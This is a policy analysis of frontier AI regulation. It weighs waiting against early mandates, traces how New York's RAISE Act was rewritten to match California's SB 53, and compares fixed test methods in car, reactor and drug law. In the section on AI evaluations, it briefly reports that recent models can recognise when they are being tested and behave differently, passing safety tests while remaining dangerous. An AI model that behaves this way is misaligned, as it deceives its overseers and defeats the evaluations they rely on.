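In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Will Rinehart (2025) draws a firmer conclusion from real options, that waiting is often the best response when technology moves faster than law. He argues that a regulator can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it knows more, and that any new rule uses up some of this flexibility. He adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated, since more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents are relevant to AI, as are consumer protection and product recall powers.

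This is a strong argument if existing law prevents a good deal of harm. Suppose it averts 30 percent of the harm in both periods of the invented example. Waiting would then cost 15.4 even with no chance of tightening, compared with 20 for a perfect but permanent mandate. But Rinehart does not estimate the share, and much of the law he lists punishes or stops harm after it has begun.

The comparison with finance is also imperfect because a company can use a real option whenever it likes, while a legislature may fail to act even when most of its members want to. A company also bears the loss if it waits too long, but the public bears the loss when a legislature does. Rinehart acknowledges one drawback of waiting that the example leaves out. Companies face uncertainty when regulators hold a power they might use later, which is partly why large technology companies ask for a single federal law.

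The case against delay is strongest where harm spreads from one system to another. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI with systems such as financial markets and power grids, whose parts interact in ways that are hard to predict. A power cut can take down the internet connections that help run the grid, causing more power cuts. In such cases, they argue, the costs of delay are often "multiplicative", while the costs of acting early are often "linear and additive". For example, if damage doubled every month, a year's delay would multiply it by about 4,000, while a safeguard would cost twelve times as much for a year as for a month.

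Kolt and colleagues also question whether waiting for evidence leads to a better decision. Lockdowns and border closures work best early in a pandemic, when officials know least. By the time officials know more, the disease may have spread too far for these measures to contain it. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators should sometimes act on partial evidence, for example by tightening safety standards when the interim results of red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, show dangerous capabilities.

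They would dispute the invented example's assumption that a late mandate prevents all the harm in period 2. If it prevented only half, waiting would cost 22 − 8*a*. Waiting would then beat a perfect mandate only if *a* exceeded *r* by more than 0.25, which is impossible if *r* is 0.75 or higher.

Kolt and colleagues limit their claim to systems with many connections and feedback loops, and say that AI in closed settings probably poses less severe risks. Most of their examples of AI failures spreading through infrastructure are hypothetical, so they show what could happen but not how likely it is. Their pandemic example also concerns measures that a government can lift in a day, which makes it a stronger argument for early temporary orders than for a permanent statute containing a particular test.

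### Preparing without regulating

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now, but should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparing for it. They call this strategy radical optionality. They base it on the assumptions that AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will eventually require some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the capacity to provide it.

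Most of the measures they propose are modest. Companies would publish some safety information and report more sensitive details to a federal agency, with audits to follow. Employees could warn the government about serious dangers even if nobody had broken a law. Governments would hire more experts, run more evaluations, share the results with allies and help developers protect model weights from theft. Winter and Bullock show how light a reporting duty can be by citing a rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned. By their account, it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

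Winter and Bullock's claim about spending goes further than their argument supports. They say that a 5 percent chance of some positive impact would justify the cost of a measure "a thousand times over". That would require success to be worth 20,000 times the cost, which is possible for a cheap measure that helps to prevent a catastrophe, but not for every measure that does a little good. In the invented example, raising the chance of tightening from 0 to 1 saves 18, so preparation that works only by raising that chance can be worth at most 18. Political capital is also scarcer than money, because legislators who spend a session on one AI bill may have no time for another.

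Turning preparation into action is a harder problem. Better information and more staff would help a government recognise danger and write a competent rule, but someone must still have the power to impose it. Winter and Bullock argue against overriding state laws too soon, noting that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. That figure is also a reason to think Congress might not act in time when the danger appears. They propose giving agencies flexible authority in advance, including rules that take effect when a specified event occurs.

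They stop short of proposing broader emergency powers because they fear that governments would abuse them. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the Department of War appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. The fear is reasonable, but emergency powers are the quickest way to act on what an agency has learned. The temporary suspension orders in the FRONTIER Act would fill part of this gap.

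Critics of government regulation have the opposite worry, that officials who have the staff and powers to regulate may find reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise they won't, but argues that companies would gain too, because a prepared government could respond to a sudden public demand for regulation in a more targeted way. The invented example gives a rough sense of the trade-off. Raising the chance of tightening by 0.1 reduces the expected loss by 1.8, while raising the chance of an unnecessary mandate in period 2 by 0.1 increases it by 0.8. Preparation would therefore do net harm only if it raised the chance of needless regulation more than twice as much as the chance of needed regulation. This ratio would be less favourable to preparation if the danger were less likely.

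Winter and Bullock also argue that people who want strict rules now should support their measures, because the measures are politically realistic, while continuing to campaign for a stricter regime. This argument holds only if the measures do not make the stricter regime harder to obtain. The measures they support include publication requirements, and a disclosure law can hinder stricter laws. In the invented example, a disclosure law that cost 1 would bring a net gain of 0.8 if it raised the chance of tightening by 0.1, and a net loss of 2.8 if it lowered that chance by the same amount.

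## How a disclosure law can block stricter law

Whether a disclosure law makes stricter law more or less likely depends on what companies and legislators do once it exists. It could make stricter law less likely if it requires only what companies already do and lawmakers then treat the problem as handled. Companies could ask other states to adopt the same text, and opponents of a stricter bill could then object that it departs from the common standard, without having to show that it is a bad idea. New York is the best place to look for this in AI law, because its legislature passed a stricter bill before there was a California law to copy.

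### California's starting point

In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law therefore requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they set danger thresholds, use outside evaluators and protect model weights. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They can meet this requirement with a system card, the document on a model's tests and risks that large developers commonly publish anyway.

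SB 53 adds some duties that not all companies had taken on voluntarily. Large developers must follow their own safety frameworks, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But the law doesn't set a level of safety that developers must meet. A developer can rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the state enforces whichever framework the company currently has.

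California's legislature can still pass stricter law. It has noted that smaller developers may need "additional legislation", and from January 2027 the Department of Technology must advise it every year on whether to update the definitions of who is covered. But SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### New York before and after

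State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which changed twice, first in the legislature and then in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. The table compares the March 2025 bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), the June text (*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025, from AGORA, an archive of AI laws), and the 2026 amendments (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*).

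| Provision | RAISE bill, March 2025 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | California SB 53, September 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to put appropriate safeguards in place | Yes | Yes | No, but large developers must follow their own frameworks | As in California |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | No |
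| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | As in March | Reportable if it causes death or injury | As in California |
| Deaths or serious injuries in the definition of harm | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
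| Maximum penalty | 5% of training compute cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training compute | As in March | Developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | As in California |
| Agency power to add reporting duties | No | No | No | Yes |

The June text was still mainly a disclosure law, but the ban and the duty to install safeguards went beyond disclosure, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce them. Because the ban did not name a test, it could not have written a weak one into law, but a developer would have had to guess what risk a judge would find unreasonable.

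*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (Axios, 2025) reported that in December 2025 Hochul crossed out the whole bill and substituted text nearly identical to California's SB 53. The sponsors had wanted a stronger law. City & State (2025) described a stalemate in which the governor treated her draft as a best offer, until legislative leaders won some changes. She signed the original June text on 19 December on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026.

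California's law cannot account for every provision New York dropped. New York's March bill required a yearly independent audit, but that requirement was gone by June, three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) nevertheless list the audit among the original Act's requirements. Whistleblower protection disappeared at the same stage, and Hochul's rewrite did not restore it, although California's law includes it.

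The ban, the safeguards duty, the higher penalties and the broader definition of a reportable incident stayed in New York's bill until California had a law, and then Hochul's draft removed them. The June text would have required a developer to report a theft of model weights that made a catastrophe more likely, but the amended text requires a report of a theft only after somebody has died or been hurt. San Francisco Public Press found that California's legislators had made the same change a few weeks before passing SB 53, and that New York's version took only 12 lines of California's text. It called the result "an exercise in post-disaster documentation", which is a little too strong, because both laws also cover incidents in which a model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt.

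Hochul might have weakened the bill even without California's SB 53. She could have vetoed it, and Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that her draft removed provisions that the industry had opposed. But SB 53 probably made the rewrite easier, because it gave her a complete replacement that another Democratic governor had already signed, and a reason for using it.

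The legislators did gain one power that California's regulators lack. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules, which Cooley notes may include "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office can therefore tighten disclosure without a new statute, but it has no clear authority to require a particular level of safety. Seven weeks after the rewrite became law, Gounardes proposed a bill, described in LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), that would make the office set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk. His bill is a reason to doubt that a disclosure law always satisfies the people who wanted more.

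### Uniformity as an argument

Calls for matching laws are easier to document than any change in lawmakers' sense of urgency. In December 2025 the super PAC Leading the Future, to which tech industry donors had pledged $100 million, ran an advertisement against the RAISE Act. According to WRVO (2025), the advertisement said that the bill "creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". California was then the only other state with a frontier AI law. After the signing, the industry group Tech:NYC welcomed New York's alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025).

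Only three months earlier, an executive of the Software & Information Industry Association had called SB 53 itself "overly prescriptive and burdensome", according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). He spoke for a different group, so this isn't one organisation changing its mind, but it shows how quickly a disputed text can become the moderate option. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI eventually endorsed SB 53. OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, now promotes "reverse federalism", in which enough states pass similar laws to create something close to a national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as moving the country toward "a common baseline".

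A common baseline does not have to prevent stricter law. The three states also copied a clause that lets developers meet some state duties by following a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that the federal standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter, though Congress could still override the state laws.

### Growing industries

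Even if nobody campaigned for uniformity, a legislature that passes a light law and plans to tighten it later may have less power to do so by then. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, calls this a race between policymakers and a new interest group. Policymakers have to learn what AI does before they know which rules to write, and they can learn much of this only from people using it. But wider use also makes the industry larger, so it can spend more on politics and deliver more votes. By the time policymakers know what to do, the industry may be able to stop them.

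Callander, a political economist at Stanford, distinguishes an industry's size from its political power. Power depends on how many voters the industry and its suppliers employ, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has and whether its voters live where they can swing elections. An AI company with enormous revenue and few employees might be weak on some of these factors. Callander cites cryptocurrency as a young industry that became powerful anyway, whose companies were the largest political contributors in the 2024 US election cycle.

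In the invented example of the previous section, a falling chance of tightening could make a mandate better than waiting. Suppose that the test is perfect and the legislature is certain to be able to repeal an unneeded mandate. If the chance of tightening is 0.7, the expected loss is 9.4 from waiting and 12 from a mandate. If the industry's growth cuts that chance to 0.5, the expected loss from waiting rises to 13, above the mandate's 12.

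This argument is about delay in general and would apply equally if California had passed no law. A disclosure law might even help policymakers in the race if incident reports showed them sooner what was going wrong. Callander's chapter is short and theoretical, and it doesn't estimate how fast the power of AI companies is growing. Its most useful suggestion here is that legislators should give an agency authority over AI early, because industry finds it harder to pressure an agency than a legislature, though it may still capture the agency. New York's new office is a modest version of such an agency.

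Callander also thinks policymakers would do best when the industry is divided. Terms.Law (2026), a legal commentary site, describes two strategies among frontier developers. Anthropic backed SB 53 and then progressively stronger bills in other states, including one in Massachusetts with language that would require independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. OpenAI favours convergence. Both companies supported the Illinois audit bill, so the difference between their strategies is smaller than this suggests.

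### Colorado's retreat to notices

Colorado started with a stricter law, its 2024 AI Act, and replaced it with a notice-based one before the original duties came into force. The 2024 Act included a duty of care meant to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed the replacement.

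Federal pressure played some part. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which threatened to withhold funds, led several states, including Colorado, to narrow their laws, but did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Polis and the legislature had been looking for changes well before the order, though, so Colorado might have rewritten the Act anyway.

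Colorado ended up with notice requirements because the mandate's supporters could not hold it, much as New York ended up with disclosure. No disclosure law had blocked Colorado's mandate. If the state's legislators later want to restore the duty of care, they will face companies that have organised their compliance around notices. It is not yet known whether that makes a second attempt harder than the first.

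### Illinois adds audits

Illinois is the strongest evidence that disclosure can lead to stricter law. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) describes the yearly audits in SB 315 as an addition to the transparency and reporting rules in California and New York. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that has campaigned for such laws, was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI endorsed the audits.

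New York's March 2025 RAISE bill would also have required a yearly audit of whether a developer was complying with the law. Legislators had dropped the audit by June 2025, when no state had a frontier disclosure law. Illinois enacted a similar requirement about a year later, when two states had such laws. If disclosure laws generally blocked audits, one would expect the reverse.

New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing dangerous models before California had a law, but unlike another state's audit requirement, the ban did not survive after California enacted one. The reason may be that an audit checks compliance with the developer's promises without changing them, while a ban replaces the developer's judgment about acceptable risk with the state's. Two cases are not enough to establish a rule, but they suggest that a common disclosure text leaves states more room to require audits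 than to impose limits on developers.

### Online privacy and dietary supplements

American online privacy followed the predicted course for a few years. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed about 1,400 websites and found that only 14 percent of the commercial sites in its random sample told visitors anything about how they used personal data. The FTC urged companies to adopt "notice and choice", which meant telling people what data they collected and letting them refuse some uses. In a 1999 university survey, about two-thirds of sites posted some notice, and the FTC told Congress that year that legislation was not yet needed.

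A year later, 88 percent of sites posted something about privacy, but only 20 percent of those collecting personal data even partly met all four of the FTC's principles of notice, choice, access to one's own data, and security. This time the Commission voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. In 2001 a new chairman decided it was too early for a law and turned to enforcement, which has often meant suing companies that broke their own published policies. SB 53 relies on much the same kind of enforcement.

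Congress protected children under 13 in 1998 and has passed privacy laws for particular industries, but it has not passed a general law to replace notice and choice. Notices don't fully explain this. In 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached a vote of the full House, partly because Californians objected that it would preempt their stronger state law.

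California did tighten its own rules. A 2003 statute required commercial websites to post privacy policies, and fifteen years later, in 2018, legislators gave residents the right to see their data, delete it and stop its sale. About twenty states now have general privacy laws. California's legislators acted quickly in the end because a property developer had gathered enough signatures to put his own privacy measure on the ballot, which he withdrew once they passed the law. New York has no equivalent way for citizens to propose a statute.

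Light regulation of dietary supplements has lasted even longer. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 treats vitamins and herbal products as a kind of food and does not require manufacturers to prove that a product is safe or effective before selling it. They must label it, and if they claim that it supports a bodily function, the label must add that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not evaluated the claim. They must also notify the FDA 75 days before selling a new ingredient, but ingredients on sale before 15 October 1994 are exempt, an example of grandfathering.

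The FDA can remove a dangerous supplement only if it proves the danger. In 1997 it proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant people took to lose weight, but it did not ban ephedra until 2004, after a number of deaths. In 2006 Congress required companies to report serious side effects, and the FDA issued manufacturing standards the following year. Neither step brought supplements closer to needing approval before sale. In 2019 the FDA commissioner estimated that the market had grown from about 4,000 products to more than 50,000, the kind of growth that worries Callander.

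This is better evidence that the rule lasted than that it was locked in. Many people who took supplements wanted the 1994 Act and would probably support it again. Congress also deliberately put the burden of proof on the FDA, so the statute itself is part of the obstacle to stricter regulation. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not restrict their own legislatures in this way.

### Why financial disclosure grew stricter

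The Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sold shares to the public to disclose their finances and have an independent accountant certify the figures. In 1934 Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could write detailed rules. The audits were weak at first. In 1938 it emerged that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, did not exist. Its auditors had not visited the warehouses. In 1939, while the SEC investigated, the accountants' professional body made it standard to observe stock counts and confirm with customers what they owed. Congress went further in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put auditors under a federal oversight board.

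Supporters of disclosure laws can fairly point to this history, but the 1933 Act required outside verification from the start. The history therefore shows how weak audits became stronger, not how a pure disclosure law acquired them. It also has a limit similar to New York's. Some states had gone beyond disclosure since 1911, when Kansas let an official refuse the sale of securities he judged unfair to investors. Federal law never adopted that kind of review, and in 1996 Congress barred states from applying it to shares listed on the main national exchanges.

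### Two chances of tightening

These cases suggest that legislators are fairly likely to add outside checks to a disclosure law. Illinois did so within a year of SB 53, and financial audits improved under an agency that could act without waiting for Congress. Legislators seem much less likely to go on to forbid unsafe releases or make developers prove safety first. New York gave up its ban, and neither supplement law nor federal securities law came to require approval before sale in the decades that followed.

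Disclosure laws are probably not the main reason for the lower figure. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, when no state had a frontier disclosure law, so opposition to strict rules was already strong. New York is the only AI case in which a disclosure text visibly displaced stricter provisions that a legislature had passed. The historical cases are also a skewed sample, since people remember privacy and supplements as examples of weak regulation because their rules changed so little.

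A legislator who passes a disclosure law as a first step towards audits can reasonably expect audits to follow, particularly if the law lets an agency add duties. A legislator who hopes the law will lead to an approval regime should assume a much lower chance of tightening when deciding whether to wait. The history of audits might justify an estimate high enough to make waiting the better choice in the invented example with a perfect test, but the history of approval before sale probably does not, at least where the legislature could easily repeal a mandate.

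## How an early mandate can fix a test method in law

An early mandate is especially hard to correct when the law names a particular test, because companies design products around the test and governments keep records in its units. Carvão, Adler and colleagues warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) that prescriptive mandates for new technologies "risk freezing early assumptions into law".

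An early mandate usually fixes a test method in law in four steps. A legislature or agency writes the best available test into a rule. Companies then design products to do well on it, sometimes in ways that make no difference outside the test. Regulators collect years of results and set targets on the same scale, while companies invest in laboratories and staff who know the procedure. Finally, researchers develop a better test. Products that met the old standard may fail the new one, and the old targets no longer mean the same thing, so even people who know the old test is wrong may have good reasons to keep it.

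### Car tests that flattered the cars

American fuel-economy standards have relied on the same test procedures for half a century. Under the U.S. Code's *Calculation of average fuel economy*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must test passenger cars with the procedures it used for model year 1975, "or procedures that give comparable results". This wording appears to rule out a more realistic test, because such a test would give different results.

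The 1975 procedures consist of two drives on rollers in a laboratory, one imitating city traffic and the other a highway. Neither drive goes faster than 97 kilometres an hour. According to DieselNet's *USA*, a guide to emissions rules, the results reflected real driving reasonably well when the standards began but now overestimate fuel economy.

Congress exempted the fuel-economy label on a new car's window from the 1975 clause, and the EPA has made the label more realistic over time. At first the agency reduced the test results by 10 percent for city driving and 22 percent for highway driving. Since model year 2008 it has also used three more tests, described in *From Laboratory to Road International* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2017), a comparison for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation.

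| Test | What it imitates | Used for fuel-economy standards | Used for window labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| City cycle | Urban driving, 34 km/h on average | Yes | Yes |
| Highway cycle | Steady driving, 78 km/h on average | Yes | Yes |
| Aggressive driving | Higher speeds and harder acceleration | No | Yes |
| Hot weather | 35°C with the air conditioning on | No | Yes |
| Cold weather | City driving at about −7°C | No | Yes |

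The EPA then takes off another 9.5 percent for conditions that a laboratory can't reproduce, such as wind and hills. Manufacturers usually calculate the label figure from the two old tests with a formula, provided they can show that its results are similar to those from all five tests.

EPA measures the same cars for two purposes, and its *Automotive Trends Report* notes that only the method for estimating real-world performance has changed. This comparison is close to a controlled experiment on the effect of naming a test in a statute.

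The error is large, but regulators know roughly how large. For model years 2012 to 2016, they assumed cars would get 20 percent fewer miles per gallon on the road than in the tests, and they later raised this to 23 percent for model years up to 2025. At 23 percent, a car that scores 40 miles per gallon would get about 31. Regulators can allow for this gap when they estimate how much fuel a standard will save, so the old test does less harm than the figure suggests. But it gives manufacturers no reason to improve anything it doesn't measure, and regulators have had to add credits for better air conditioning and other technologies whose benefits don't show up in the tests.

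Europe's test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), did more damage. It dated from the 1970s and was last updated in 1998. Laboratories ran it in warm rooms with the cars' air conditioning off, and its tolerances suited the instruments of the 1970s. Tietge and colleagues list ways manufacturers could exploit the test, such as shaving or baking the tyres, opening the brake calipers and measuring resistance on unusually smooth tracks.

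In 2009 the EU set its first binding limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, and used NEDC test results to decide who had met it. A manufacturer above the limit had to pay up to €95 per car for each extra gram per kilometre. Official emissions went from falling by about 1 percent a year to falling by about 3 percent a year, but the gap between official and real emissions began to grow faster.

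Official emissions fell 30 percent, from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017. ICCT's *From laboratory to road* series, which compares official figures with drivers' fuel records, found that the average gap rose from 9 percent in 2001 to 42 percent in 2015 and then settled at 39 percent. Emissions on the road therefore fell only 11 percent, from about 185 grams to 165. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising* similarly reports that the gap cancelled about two-thirds of the official improvement.

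The age of the cycle doesn't explain all of this. European manufacturers paid the laboratories that tested their cars, a conflict of interest that also affects auditors, and the EU had no central authority that could recall vehicles or impose fines for false results. In the United States, the EPA repeats about 15 percent of manufacturers' label tests and can fine the manufacturers. The American test is about as old as the NEDC, but Tietge and colleagues found that the American gap grew much more slowly. Close supervision may therefore reduce the problems caused by an old test.

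The EU eventually replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which applied to new vehicle types from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. In early results, official emissions averaged about 21 percent higher than under the NEDC. The ICCT put the gap between official and real-world figures at about 14 percent for 2018 cars tested under the WLTP, against about 40 percent under the NEDC. The EU had already set its next target, 95 grams, on the NEDC scale, so officials had to convert results from one test to the other. Peter Mock of the ICCT warned in *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* that the WLTP had loopholes of its own. More recent fuel records suggest that the gap is slowly widening again.

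### Tests that demanded too much

In reactor safety, the error was in the opposite direction. In January 1974 American regulators set out how to calculate whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work if a large pipe broke. The calculated temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, had to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,204°C). Appendix K of the regulations prescribed pessimistic assumptions, such as that the reactor had been running at 102 percent of its licensed power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1999) later explained that regulators needed these assumptions because they lacked experimental evidence.

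Later research showed how pessimistic Appendix K was. Rohatgi, Yuelys-Miksis and Saha (1987), in *Determination of Appendix K Conservatisms for Westinghouse Pressurized Water Reactors Using TRAC-PD2/MOD1*, simulated a complete pipe break in one reactor design. With realistic assumptions, the cladding reached about 527°C, far below the legal limit of 1,204°C. The manufacturer's licensing calculation under Appendix K gave about 1,190°C, only 14 degrees below the limit.

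This error cost money. In the Federal Register (1988), the NRC estimated that running a plant at 5 percent higher power would be worth $18 million to $127 million, depending on the plant. It also argued that the excessive margin used up resources that could improve safety elsewhere. In 1983, NRC staff had started to work around the problem by accepting statistical methods for every part of the calculation that Appendix K did not prescribe. In September 1988, fourteen years after the original rule, the NRC let operators use realistic models if they estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying below the limit.

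The old method nevertheless survived. The NRC had asked whether it should phase out Appendix K, and 17 of the 21 respondents wanted to keep it indefinitely. Several said it would be unfair to make operators with nothing to gain redo their calculations. The NRC agreed, and it reported that most emergency-cooling calculations still followed Appendix K in 2000. An operator that would benefit from a realistic model can switch to one, so this is not really lock-in.

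A harder case was one of the formulas that Appendix K listed as acceptable, which estimated how quickly boiling water carries heat away from the fuel. Research showed that it overestimated cooling in some conditions, which was a dangerous error. The NRC removed the formula from the list but let operators keep it in models it had already approved, because the other assumptions in those models were so pessimistic. An operator would lose this permission if it made a change to its model that lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more. The NRC had a good safety reason for this condition, but it meant that an operator could keep using a formula known to be wrong as long as it left the rest of its model largely unchanged.

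American drug law took far longer to change. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the Act as later amended required tests on animals before trials on people. Congress removed that requirement in December 2022. Like the NRC's reform, the new law allowed alternatives, such as cell cultures and computer models, without banning the old method. The size of the error is hard to state. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, as critics often point out, but many of these fail for reasons that have little to do with animal tests, and nobody can count the useful drugs that animal tests wrongly stopped. For most of the 84 years between the two laws there was also no adequate alternative, so the requirement can count as locked in only towards the end.

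The car and reactor cases suggest that the chance of revising a mandate depends on whether the regulated companies lose or gain from its errors. Reactor operators were losing money under Appendix K, and nearly all the industry's general comments supported the 1988 reform. European carmakers benefited from the NEDC, which made their cars look cleaner, so they had little reason to ask for a realistic test. Much of the evidence against the NEDC came from outside researchers who collected fuel records from more than a million drivers. The EU still replaced the test within nine years of its first binding limit, so companies that gain from a bad test cannot always keep it.

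### How quickly AI evaluations age

Tests of AI models may stay useful for only a year or two, whereas a car test can last for decades because cars change slowly. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the set and cut this tier from 50 problems to 43, but the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise.

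Many evaluations of dangerous capabilities score a model on a fixed set of tasks, as mathematics benchmarks do. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it. If the act had relied on a test that became outdated as quickly as FrontierMath's hardest tier, the test would have stopped distinguishing between the best models before the act took effect.

Some tests stop working because models outgrow their range. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It put this at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a law had set a limit of 40 hours, nobody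 could yet use these tasks to tell whether a model had crossed it.

Tests can also be faulty from the start. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 after finding that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. The faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the set, enough to make comparisons between the best models nearly meaningless.

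Developers and outside researchers have also found that recent models can often detect when they are being tested, and that some then behave differently. Car emissions tests have had a similar problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised the official test and ran the full emission controls only then. An AI model can learn to recognise tests during ordinary training, without anyone writing software for that purpose. A test that a statute describes in detail, and that every developer runs for years, is probably easier to recognise than one that changes often.

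An outdated test can be too strict or too lenient, depending on how the law uses it. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above a certain level on a biology test. Once every new model scores that high, the law will burden developers whose models pose little danger. They will complain, as reactor operators did, and lawmakers will probably hear about the problem quickly. But suppose a law treats good behaviour on a test as evidence that a model is safe. A model that recognises the test may pass it while remaining dangerous, and its developer has little reason to complain. Lawmakers are therefore probably least likely to revise a mandate when its errors are most dangerous.

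The earlier invented example comparing waiting with an early mandate can also show the effect of an ageing test. Suppose the mandate's test averts all the harm in period 1 but only half the harm in period 2 unless the legislature updates the mandate, which it does with probability *r*. The mandate's expected cost is then 30 − 18*r*, compared with 20 − 8*r* if the test stays perfect. If *r* is 0.5, ageing raises the expected cost from 16 to 21, and waiting would be better even if the chance of tightening were only 0.06. Because most of the harm in the example comes in period 2, a test that starts perfect but ages this badly has almost as high an expected cost as one that was weak from the beginning.

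### Ways to write the duty

The state frontier AI laws, like the FRONTIER Act bill, set a training-compute threshold but name no evaluation, so lawmakers have not yet repeated Congress's mistake of fixing the fuel economy test method in law. They will again have to decide whether to name an evaluation if they move from requiring disclosure to setting a level of safety.

| What the law requires | Example | What can become outdated | What a regulator has to do |
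|---|---|---|---|
| A named test | US fuel-economy procedures of 1975 | The test and every target on its scale | Check that the company ran the test properly |
| State-of-the-art methods | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Standards and guidance written under the law | Know current research well enough to say that a method is behind |
| A numerical limit, with a free choice of method | US reactor rule of 1988 | The limit | Review each company's method |
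| A general result | New York's June 2025 ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Very little | Persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, a duty the Code of Practice builds on. This wording lets requirements rise as research improves, without an amendment to the Act. But "standardised" and "state of the art" can conflict, since a standards body may need years to agree on a protocol. Developers also run many of the most advanced evaluations themselves, so they partly decide what the state of the art is. If they all put less effort into testing, the standard could fall.

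The United Kingdom has no law of this kind. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible regulator that would apply broad principles to the most advanced AI development. This would keep particular methods out of the statute but leave much to the regulator's judgment.

The standard objection to vague duties is that they are hard to enforce. A regulator can use arithmetic to check whether a carmaker's fleet met 130 grams per kilometre, but it needs experts to judge whether a developer used state-of-the-art methods, and the best-informed experts may work for the developer. Courts may also hesitate to punish a company for falling short of a standard that nobody had spelled out. Companies dislike vagueness too, because they cannot be sure in advance that they have complied. These objections are serious, and they are stronger when the regulator has few technical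 staff.

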